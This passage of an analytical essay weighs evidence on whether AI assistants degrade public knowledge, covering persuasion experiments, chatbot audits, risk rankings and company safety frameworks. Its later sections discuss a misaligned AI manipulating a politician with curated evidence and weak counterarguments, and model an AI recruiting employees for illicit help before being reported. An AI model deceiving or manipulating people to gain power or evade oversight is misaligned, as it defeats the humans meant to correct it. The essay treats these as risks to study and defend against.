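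The adjustment cut the standard error to 0.018, or 0.45 of its original size. The unexplained variation must therefore have been about 0.45², or a fifth, of the total. Recruiting five times as many people would have reduced the standard error by the same amount.

Even so, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 2.8 × 0.018 ≈ 0.05 SD or larger, and the effect it found was smaller. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, an identical experiment would reach significance on a two-sided test slightly less than half the time. Velez and colleagues had registered a one-sided test, which looks only for movement in the direction the chatbot argued and would reach significance about 60% of the time. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.034 SD would have required about 5,600 people at the end of the study instead of 2,566. The result is strong evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't distinguish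 an effect of 0.01 SD from one of 0.06 SD.

### Longer field experiments

Eight weeks is too short to test the prediction about repeated exposure. If hidden persuasion added 0.005 SD a week, the effect after eight weeks would be 0.04 SD, close to what Velez and colleagues found. None of their weekly surveys would have detected it reliably, because each had a standard error between 0.017 and 0.020. At that rate, the effect after a year would be 0.26 SD if none of it faded, not far below the effect of an overt conversation. Fading makes such steady growth unlikely, but only a longer experiment can rule it out.

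The comparison between users who saw more arguments and those who saw fewer is also weaker evidence against growth than it looks. The estimate was almost exactly zero, but the plausible range was −0.045 to 0.038 SD for each standard deviation of extra predicted exposure. At the top of that range, people with moderately more exposure would have moved about twice as far as the average participant.

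A year-long study would be less precise than a shorter one because opinions measured a year earlier predict current ones less well. If the earlier opinions explained 60% of the variation instead of 80%, detecting an effect of 0.034 SD would take about 5,400 people per group. More participants would also drop out. Researchers could reduce both problems by surveying people monthly and studying an assistant that participants already use.

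Repeating the experiment with better models would test the most important prediction in the table. If the second experiment were the same size, the standard error of the difference between the two results would be 0.018 × √2 ≈ 0.025, so the effect would have to rise by about 0.07 SD for the increase to be reliably detectable. The newer model would have to be about three times as effective in ordinary use, at around 0.10 SD, and a doubling could easily be missed. Testing the old and new models side by side in one larger experiment would be better, because the issue and the political climate would be the same for both.

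### Giving people an assistant or taking it away

Experiments on hidden persuasion measure what a company could do on purpose. To measure how assistants affect people's knowledge without that intent, researchers can randomly give people access or take it away. As more people adopt AI, it becomes hard to find people who don't already use it, so taking access away will probably become the main design.

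Zhao and colleagues showed that paying people to stop using ChatGPT can work. They paid users $40 a week, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI services and recorded lapses. Of the people in the two-week group who finished the study, 81% complied fully. But the researchers designed the study to detect effects of 0.3 SD, and they measured loneliness and social life, not what people knew. An experiment able to detect a change of 0.1 SD in factual knowledge would need about 3,100 people, or fewer if it adjusted for scores on an earlier quiz. Paying 3,100 people at the same rates would cost about $200,000, which is small by the standards of medical trials.

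Dropouts are a bigger obstacle. In the group that stopped for two weeks, 86% finished, against 74% of the control group, who stopped for one day and were paid much less. Zhao and colleagues corrected for this gap, and their results held up. But in a study of knowledge, if the extra people who left the control group knew half a standard deviation less than those who stayed, their absence alone would create a false difference of about 0.07 SD, twice the stealth effect. Paying both groups equally would help narrow the gap in dropout.

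A null result also doesn't rule out a small effect. Before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, researchers at CSMaP, New York University's centre for social media, AI and politics, ran an experiment in which some of more than 700 WhatsApp users had to go without the app's multimedia content. *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds* reports that the users who did saw fewer false rumours but did not hold significantly more accurate beliefs. With about 350 people per group and no statistical adjustment, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 0.2 standard deviations or more.

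In the British trials, chatbot users learned as much as people using a search engine, but the results don't establish that the two tools are equivalent. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat differences within 0.05 of zero, on their scale, as negligible. They estimated a difference of 0.02, but the plausible range ran from −0.09 to 0.13, and all of it would have to fall within 0.05 of zero to show equivalence. Research with a search engine improved beliefs by about 0.26 on the same scale, so AI could have been anywhere from a third less useful than search to 50% more useful. By contrast, *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* reports an experiment with 922 people in the United States and India in which users of GPT-4o said they had learned more but were worse at spotting misinformation. This suggests that asking people how much they have learned can't replace testing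 them.

Researchers also need to test how well people judge news without AI. In a study that MIT Media Lab describes, 67 people attended three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged news items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new items without help. According to MIT News, they were 21% more accurate with the chatbot's help, but by the fourth week they had become worse at judging new items alone. The sample was small, and since everyone used the chatbot, tiredness or harder items could explain the decline. A control group that judged the same items without AI would show whether they did. The worried side would expect unaided judgement to decline, while the sceptics would ask how often people will have to judge news without AI.

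### What the public knows

None of these experiments shows whether the public as a whole is becoming better or worse informed. For that, survey organisations would have to ask representative samples factual questions every year. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment on social media feeds, used a suitable format. Participants saw five recent political headlines, two or three of which the researchers had altered to be false, and marked each as true, false or unsure. The "unsure" option is useful because access to AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance.

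Two surveys of 2,000 people each can reliably detect a change of about 4.4 percentage points in the share who get a question right. A ten-question quiz can detect smaller changes. If scores typically vary by 20 points, 1,600 people per survey are enough to detect a two-point change in the average. The choice of questions is a larger source of error, because one year's headlines may be harder than the next year's. Repeating some questions about lasting facts, such as the crime rate or how vaccines work, would give a fixed point of comparison.

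If accuracy fell, the cause could still be something other than AI, such as politicians lying more or local newspapers closing. Researchers could narrow down the cause by also checking how accurately chatbots answer the quiz questions. If assistants are changing what people believe, beliefs should become less accurate on the questions that assistants answer wrongly and more accurate on those they answer correctly, and both changes should be larger among heavy users. Few other causes would produce that pattern.

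Surveys could also measure how well the public recovers from false beliefs, which distinguishes collapse from a modest decline. When a statistics office or a court corrects a widespread false claim, researchers could ask people a week, a month and six months later whether they accept the correction. If acceptance fell year after year, or one camp stopped accepting corrections altogether, the public would be losing the commonly trusted institutions that recovery depends on.

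### Auditing the answers

Outside audits are the fastest way to detect a slanted assistant. Velez and colleagues' chatbot raised universal basic income (UBI) in about 3.4% of its conversations. If an ordinary chatbot raises it in 0.5%, an auditor could reliably tell the two apart with about 350 conversations with each, while detecting the effect on opinions would take thousands of people. But the chatbot argued against whatever each user already thought, so an auditor using blank accounts might notice that it raised UBI more often but see no lean. To find the slant, auditors would have to pose as users with known views.

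Chatbots' accuracy in an audit depends heavily on how the questions are asked. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC reports from the same day. The best scored over 90%, but lost 11–13% when they had to answer in their own words. When the questions contained a false detail, models that had scored 88–96% fell to 19–70%. People who misremember the news ask questions like these, so an audit without them will make chatbots look safer than they are.

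NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots with claims it knows to be false. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Part of the rise came from chatbots declining fewer questions. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), most chatbots used to decline questions about politics and the news, but by 2025 they answered every prompt. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% for January 2026.

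Each of these audits used only about ten claims. If the rate typically varies by 20 points from one claim to another, an average over ten claims has a standard error of 20 ÷ √10 ≈ 6 points, and the difference between two audits has a standard error of about 9. The fall from 35% to 28% could therefore easily be chance, and even the earlier doubling is only just distinguishable from chance. By contrast, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) studied the AI summaries above Google's search results using 55,393 trending queries over 40 days. Nearly 30% of the sites those summaries cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. An audit on that scale, repeated every few months, could detect a gradual change in which sources a company favours.

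Audits also need a baseline. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test, run with NewsGuard, that compared chatbots with web search. The chatbots did better than the reporters had expected. A chatbot that repeats one false claim in ten may still leave people better informed if the search results they relied on before were worse.

Audits can't show whether people believe the answers or check them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed the browsing of 900 Americans for a month and found that they clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to AI Overviews. Accurate citations protect few readers if hardly anyone opens them, though they help the journalists and researchers who check answers for others.

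### Counting influence operations

Records of exposed influence operations are the only direct evidence about determined liars, but they don't show how many operations escaped notice. A method ecologists use to count fish could help estimate that number. Suppose an AI company finds 30 operations, and outside researchers working independently find 20, of which 10 are on the company's list. The researchers caught a third of the company's 30, so their own 20 are probably about a third of all operations, for a total of about 60. The true total is likely higher, because both teams catch careless operators more easily.

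The records may also become less informative. OpenAI's scale measures how far content spreads in public, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations. A private conversation can change someone's mind without spreading, so investigators would have to estimate how many people replied and how long they stayed. Those two factors also limit campaign chatbots.

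### What averages hide

An average effect can be tiny because everyone moved a little or because a few people moved a lot. Suppose an assistant shifts 1% of its users by 2 SD and leaves the rest alone. The average effect is 0.02 SD, and detecting it would take about 39,000 people per group without adjustment. Now suppose those users end up holding a dangerous belief that 0.5% of people hold anyway, such as that a neighbour is poisoning them. The share holding it rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, which researchers can detect with about 1,550 people per group if they count the belief directly. Large experiments should therefore name a few severe outcomes in advance and count them.

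Other harms depend on which few people are affected. Changing the minds of ten officials who license medicines could do more damage than moving the whole public by 0.03 SD, and an opinion survey would not detect it. An ordinary experiment on officials would not help much either, since two groups of 50 would reveal only effects above about 0.56 SD. It would be more practical to have two officials judge each case, one with AI advice and one without, and check whether their decisions differ consistently in one direction. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related worry, that AI systems with the wrong goals could persuade the people who audit them. AI companies could test this by planting known faults in a system and checking whether staff who discuss the results with it miss more of them than staff who don't.

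The hardest effects to measure appear only when nearly everyone uses the same assistant. Someone who gives up AI for a month still reads newspapers written with its help and talks to friends who rely on it, so comparing individuals misses any change that affects both groups. Researchers would have to randomise whole communities, for example by choosing which towns get a free assistant in their schools and libraries first. If they surveyed 100 people in each of 100 towns, and differences between towns accounted for 2% of the variation in opinions, the 10,000 answers would carry about as much information as 3,400 from independently sampled people, enough to detect effects of about 0.1 standard deviations. Audits cost less and can examine part of the question. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots asked about the same events drew on noticeably different sources, which is some evidence against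 the fear of a single shared view. A better measure would be how often the leading assistants give the same wrong answer.

### Results that should change minds

The thresholds below are the author's judgement, not published standards. Ideally, researchers from both camps would agree on their own thresholds before anyone collected data.

| Measurement | Result that should move the sceptics | Result that should move the worried side |
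|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion, repeated with much better models | An effect of assignment of 0.10 SD or more | A plausible range that lies wholly below 0.05 SD |
| The same experiment run for a year | Above 0.15 SD and still rising | No more than 0.05 SD higher after twelve months than after three |
| A month without AI, then a factual quiz taken unaided | People who stopped score at least 0.10 SD higher | They score the same or lower |
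| Yearly quiz, compared with audits | In two years, accuracy falls by 5 points more on questions assistants get wrong than on other questions | The gap stays under 2 points for three years while more people use AI for news |
| Acceptance of official corrections after six months | Falls by 10 points in three years | Stays within 3 points |
| Reliance on an assistant after the press exposes a deliberate slant | Fewer than one user in ten cuts back | More than one in four cuts back or starts checking elsewhere |

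The first threshold is 0.10 SD because that is roughly the smallest rise that a repeat of the experiment, with the same sample sizes, could clearly detect. The second, 0.15 SD, is about four-tenths of the effect of one overt conversation. The thresholds for the quiz and for corrections are rougher because they depend on how much quiz accuracy and acceptance of corrections now vary from year to year, which nobody knows.

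The one existing field experiment falls between the two columns. Its estimate of 0.034 SD is far below the level that should change the sceptics' minds, but its plausible range reaches 0.069 SD, which is too high to reassure the worried side. Even a large persuasive effect would not show collapse, because opinions can shift back. Of the six measurements, the one on corrections most directly tests whether the public can still recover from its mistakes. It needs no company data, and a polling organisation could start now, while there is still time to record a baseline.

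## How high the risk should rank

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meetings, published a survey in which about 1,500 experts and policy makers ranked misinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum attributed much of the concern to AI, which hostile groups might use to flood the world with false stories. Sceptics replied the same year that AI-based disinformation was probably no great threat to western democracies.

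Most of their reasons are familiar: few people see much false content, and persuading anyone is hard. They also argued that governments, large companies and established newspapers will have better AI than fringe propagandists, and so can do anything propagandists do with it, but better. At the time, GPT-4 would rebut the claim that the 2020 American election was stolen but refused to defend it. The argument about better AI holds only if good messages cancel bad ones, and people who distrust the authorities may never look at what the authorities publish. It also suggests a different danger, that AI could help those already in power drown out dissent.

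In the 2025 survey, misinformation again ranked first among risks over the next two years. The survey drew on more than 900 experts, policymakers and industry leaders, according to IISD, a sustainability research institute. A year later, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranked misinformation second over two years. Over ten years it ranked fourth, with "adverse outcomes of AI" fifth, according to a summary from the World Economic Forum (2026). Respondents ranked misinformation fifth for 2026 alone. Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026) reports that 7% chose it, against 18% for geoeconomic confrontation, in which states use trade and finance as weapons.

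These rankings show what worries a group of well-informed people. They cover all misinformation, most of which has nothing to do with AI. A risk can also fall a place because another one rose. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked only 30th over the next two years, so respondents seem to regard AI as a problem for later. A collapse of public epistemics caused by AI could count as either misinformation or an adverse outcome of AI.

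### The case for a low rank

Evidence from ordinary life favours the sceptics. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by about a thirtieth of a standard deviation, and fewer than one in ten American adults had asked a chatbot about the 2026 elections by mid-October. Tadepalli adds that every campaign and intelligence agency can now get technology that beats champion debaters in experiments. If it worked as well outside experiments, its effects should be visible by now.

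Linch, who is on the worried side, has noticed a similar pattern in workplace AI use. People in industries that depend on persuasion use AI about as much as other office workers. Software engineers use it far more, as one would expect in a field where AI matches professionals at many tasks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a salesperson who works by phone or in person has little use for a chatbot that writes well, and a covert operator would not advertise using one.

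Even successful persuaders may not get what they wanted. Burtell and Woodside (2023) give the example of Upton Sinclair, who wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism and instead led Americans to demand safer food. A government that floods a rival country with arguments may change that country's politics in ways nobody planned. This unpredictability makes deliberate control less likely, though an unplanned change can still do harm.

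Alarm can also do harm. A law against misinformation requires someone to decide what is false, and a government with that power can use it on its critics. The law would also miss most of the damage unless it banned true reports, since many of the headlines that put Americans off COVID vaccines were accurate. Warnings about AI can lead people to doubt election results that AI never affected. They also draw attention away from human causes that a rule about AI would not stop, such as politicians who repeat false stories on television.

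### The case for a high rank

Linch's case rests on what AI may soon be able to do, not on its effects so far. Superhuman persuasion would be a key capability in many of the earliest and most likely ways for AI to take power from people. Even without a takeover, it could lock in preferences that people would have dropped on reflection. Linch thinks most AI safety researchers treat persuasion as one risk among many and should rank it near the top.

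Persuasion is linked to takeover because an AI that cannot yet act in the world by itself needs people to act for it. It may not have to change their politics. One of Linch's examples is persuading each general that all the other generals support a coup. If every general would rather be on the winning side, that belief can become true even though none of them likes the coup any more than before. Opinion surveys would miss this kind of persuasion.

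By "superhuman", Linch means AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, not hypnosis or a magic phrase. Most of the essay predates a November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up AI research. In an added note, Linch writes that superhuman persuasion now seems somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated, and that pausing AI looks like a greater priority. This weakens the claim that persuasion is among the *earliest* routes to takeover. If AI that can do all of its makers' research comes first, it may have other ways to gain power, such as breaking into computer systems.

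*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might persuade a single politician. In the story, the politician's AI adviser is nearly always right, and the one time the politician ignored its warning, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI then claims that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining the politician. The chief of staff has noticed odd behaviour, a think tank has published damning graphs, and constituents send angry emails, but most of this evidence traces back to the same AI. When the politician asks for the other side, the AI offers the weakest counterarguments it can find. Politicians who refuse to trust such a system would avoid this manipulation but would work more slowly than their rivals.

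Rulers have always had advisers with hidden agendas and have coped by listening to several who dislike each other. This works while the advisers are independent and the ruler can follow the argument. It fails if one AI system is behind the staff memos, the think tank reports and the incoming mail, or if policy becomes too complicated for anyone to judge without AI. Rival AI systems could expose each other's lies, but they would need both a reason and an opportunity to do so. A politician who saw two of them disagree might also dismiss it as an ordinary AI mistake.

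Yang and colleagues make a case that doesn't depend on AI taking over or having superhuman ability. They argue that humanity's capacity to deal with any danger may depend on how well its institutions can still work out what is true, and that it may be critical to act before that capacity erodes. A vaccine, for example, protects only a population willing to take it. The argument is plausible, but they don't estimate how much worse the response to other dangers would become. Even the direction of AI's effect is uncertain, since they also think AI could be an unprecedented tool for improving how people reason, though not by default.

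### From today's results to superhuman persuasion

Experiments give some reason to doubt that AI's lead will keep growing as quickly. AI beat coached debaters by writing longer replies much faster, and people can read only so much in ten minutes. In the large British study, ten times as much training compute went with only about 1.6 extra points of opinion change. At that rate, raising the 13-point effect in the contest with experts to 26 would take about eight tenfold increases, or 100 million times the compute. Choosing the replies predicted to be most persuasive added little to the largest models' effect.

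These limits concern opinion change in a single text conversation. Linch has in mind feats like building a religious movement or winning a power struggle inside a company, which hardly anyone has tested AI on. Some sceptics expect such skills to come late. People who could sway others probably had more surviving children, so evolution had a long time to improve human persuasion, while skill at algebra brought little such advantage. Machines might therefore overtake people in mathematics long before politics. Famous politicians also tend to rise once, in one country, under favourable circumstances, so political success may depend less on skill than it seems.

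Tadepalli has a similar doubt for a different reason. It is easy to check whether a model is improving at programming, because a program either runs or fails, but nobody can quickly grade a friendship or a political movement. He treats persuasion as a rare case where researchers can compare test scores on such a vague task with real-world results, and so far those results have fallen far short of what one would expect from the scores.

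Binder gives a reason to expect more. He compares a persuader to a market maker, a firm that buys shares from people who want to sell now and holds them until someone wants to buy. Everyone gains, and the firm takes a cut. An AI could likewise look for actions that benefit both the person it is talking to and whoever runs it. Honest persuasion of this kind sets a minimum for how persuasive AI can be, and Binder thinks that for sufficiently intelligent models this minimum is likely to be well above human level. People would have no reason to resist, because the claims would be true. That is good for their beliefs, but an AI could still gain a lot of power through thousands of deals that each benefited the other party.

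Takeover also needs a different kind of success from an election. A campaign has to persuade many people a little, while an AI looking for illicit help has to persuade one or two people completely before anyone raises the alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it approaches the employees of an AI company one at a time. Each has a 0.5% chance of helping and a 5% chance of reporting it, and otherwise ignores it. If nobody ever reported anything, the chance that at least one of 500 employees helped would be 92%. With reporting, the chance that someone helps before someone else reports is only:

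0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 5) ≈ 9%

An AI four times as persuasive would raise this to 2 ÷ (2 + 5) ≈ 29%. If employees became five times less likely to report, the original AI would reach 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1) ≈ 33%. So the danger depends on employees' readiness to report as much as on the AI's persuasiveness, and a company can test and train that readiness. A clever AI would try to make its request look too ordinary to report, as in the story of the politician.

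### A ranking with invented numbers

Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. Suppose four other risks facing a country carry 600, 250, 100 and 50 points of expected harm over ten years, 1,000 in all. AI's damage to public epistemics has three parts:

- Ordinary harm, such as false beliefs and a few bad votes, costs 5 points on the sceptical estimate.
- An extreme outcome, such as a takeover or a collapse that society cannot reverse, would cost 10,000 points, and the sceptics put its probability at 0.01%.
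- Poor public reasoning makes the response to the other four risks worse and so raises their 1,000 points by some percentage, which the sceptics put at 0.2%.

| Assumptions | Ordinary harm | Extreme outcome | Effect on other risks | Total | Rank among five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical throughout | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 5th |
| Ordinary harm three times as large | 15 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 5th |
| Extreme outcome has a 1% chance | 5 | 100 | 2 | 107 | 3rd |
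| Other risks become 5% worse | 5 | 1 | 50 | 56 | 4th |
| Worried throughout | 15 | 100 | 50 | 165 | 3rd |

Tripling the average effect doesn't change the risk's rank. Ordinary harm alone would have to be nearly 20 times the sceptical estimate to lift the risk to third place, but raising the chance of the extreme outcome from one in 10,000 to one in 100 is enough to do so. Two people can therefore agree about every experiment on persuasion and still rank the risk very differently.

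New experiments should change the estimated probability of an extreme outcome only a little. Suppose a field result as weak as the eight-week study's would occur 60% of the time if an extreme outcome were coming and 90% of the time if it were not. Someone who thought the outcome 1% likely should then lower that estimate to about 0.7%. In the third row of the table, the total would fall from 107 to 74 and the risk would drop from third to fourth. The result matters, but its effect is limited because weak persuasion from today's models is likely in either case.

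Anyone can abuse this method by attaching a tiny chance of an enormous disaster to a favourite risk, which pushes it to the top. A fair comparison therefore has to count the extreme outcomes of the other risks too. The part of the score for AI's effect on other risks can also be negative. If AI improved public reasoning enough to make the other four risks 2% smaller, that part would be −20 points, and on the sceptics' other numbers AI would do more good than harm.

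### How AI companies classify the risk

AI companies face the same question when they decide which abilities to test before releasing a model. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. The first version, from December 2023, included persuasion as a risk category. OpenAI removed it in the second version (2025) and now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

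To qualify, a capability must have a plausible path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company must be able to measure the capability. The harm must not have been possible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI explains briefly that persuasion does not fit these criteria.

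Persuasion meets some of the criteria better than that suggests. Researchers routinely measure it, and the harm can be severe. If discouraging stories on Facebook kept 3 million Americans from getting a COVID vaccine, which is the upper estimate, and one in a thousand of them died as a result, that would be 3,000 deaths. But people wrote those stories without AI, so the harm was not new. The last criterion is the hardest for persuasion to meet, because most opinion changes fade and corrections often work. A collapse would be hard to reverse by definition, so it would qualify, though it would happen gradually. By the time a company could demonstrate it, a threshold for releasing models would be of little use.

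OpenAI addresses persuasion by other means. It forbids using its products to manipulate political views, restricts their use for campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse such as influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that this means monitoring how people use models after release. The company also says many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and it supports a technical standard and state laws for tracing where media came from. The main objection in the critical essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* is that persuasion is no longer even a research category, meaning a capability OpenAI studies because it might qualify later. Some research categories still cover parts of persuasion under other names. Long-range autonomy includes successful "social engineering" (tricking people into giving help or access), and another category includes deceiving the people or systems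 that oversee a model.

Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) went the other way and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", a point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) described a study with human participants that measured how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries to. Some participants used a model explicitly instructed to steer them, others used one without those instructions, and a comparison group used no AI.

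Google DeepMind kept the manipulation level in the April 2026 revision of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, but labelled it exploratory and warned that it might change substantially. The company argues against security measures that would slow innovation much, because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself. The framework also has a gap, because the manipulation level is about people misusing a model, and the safety review it triggers applies before outside release, not to use within the company. Linch's fear includes AI that manipulates people for its own ends, and its first targets could be the staff who work with it. The framework's provisions on misaligned models cover internal use, but they concern skill at evading oversight, not skill at persuading people.

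Whether a company tracks a capability affects which safeguards it applies. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, which requires stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring of OpenAI's most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. A model more persuasive than any human would trigger no such measures under the 2025 framework, which has no threshold for persuasion. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, but the reasons were Astra's hacking ability and a break-in by an unreleased model at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Who will apply the new version is disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported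 that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

### What to do on either view

Some measures are worth their cost whichever side is right, and outside audits are among the cheapest. They would reassure the public if assistants are fair and catch a slant early if they are not. Companies have begun to give outside evaluators access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company to evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of its models. Auditors could also test for political slant and persuasive skill, and could publish cases in which a model lies, so that officials who rely on the model learn of them from another source. These audits will not cover governments that run their own models.

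Disclosure rules also suit both sides, because nobody has to decide what is true to enforce them. The rules should reveal who is speaking and on whose instructions. A campaign chatbot that texts voters should name its sponsor, and an AI company should publish changes to an assistant's standing instructions, which would have exposed the change behind Grok's claims about South Africa within hours. Such rules will probably have modest effects, since bare labels did little in experiments and only a fuller warning reduced persuasion.

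Better measurement and support for election offices, statistics agencies and courts also belong here. Measurement is the most urgent, since nobody can record a baseline afterwards. Sceptics want to support these institutions because politicians are already attacking them, and the worried side wants to because a public that still trusts them can recover from a wave of false beliefs.

Other measures are worthwhile only if the extreme outcomes are likely enough. Governments could stop AI systems in different departments from sharing a common memory, which would make it harder for one system to plant the same lie everywhere, and could set rival systems to check each other's advice. AI companies could test whether a model can talk employees into breaking rules, reward employees who report an attempt, and delay the release of a model that does too well. These measures make AI slower and less useful,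 and if today's limits on persuasion last, the money spent on them would mostly be wasted. A release threshold is the exception, because it imposes little burden until a model crosses it, so even someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in 1,000 might agree to it.

If the sceptics are right, the best policy would be to drop most measures aimed specifically at AI. Funds for detecting fakes could go to local newspapers or to getting more people to accept reliable news, and public warnings about AI and elections could become rarer and more specific. Governments could also encourage people to put political questions to mainstream chatbots, which in experiments left them about as well informed as a search engine did. People more worried about AI would oppose this, because it would deepen reliance on a few assistants, and they think that reliance would make a later slant in the assistants'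 answers very dangerous.
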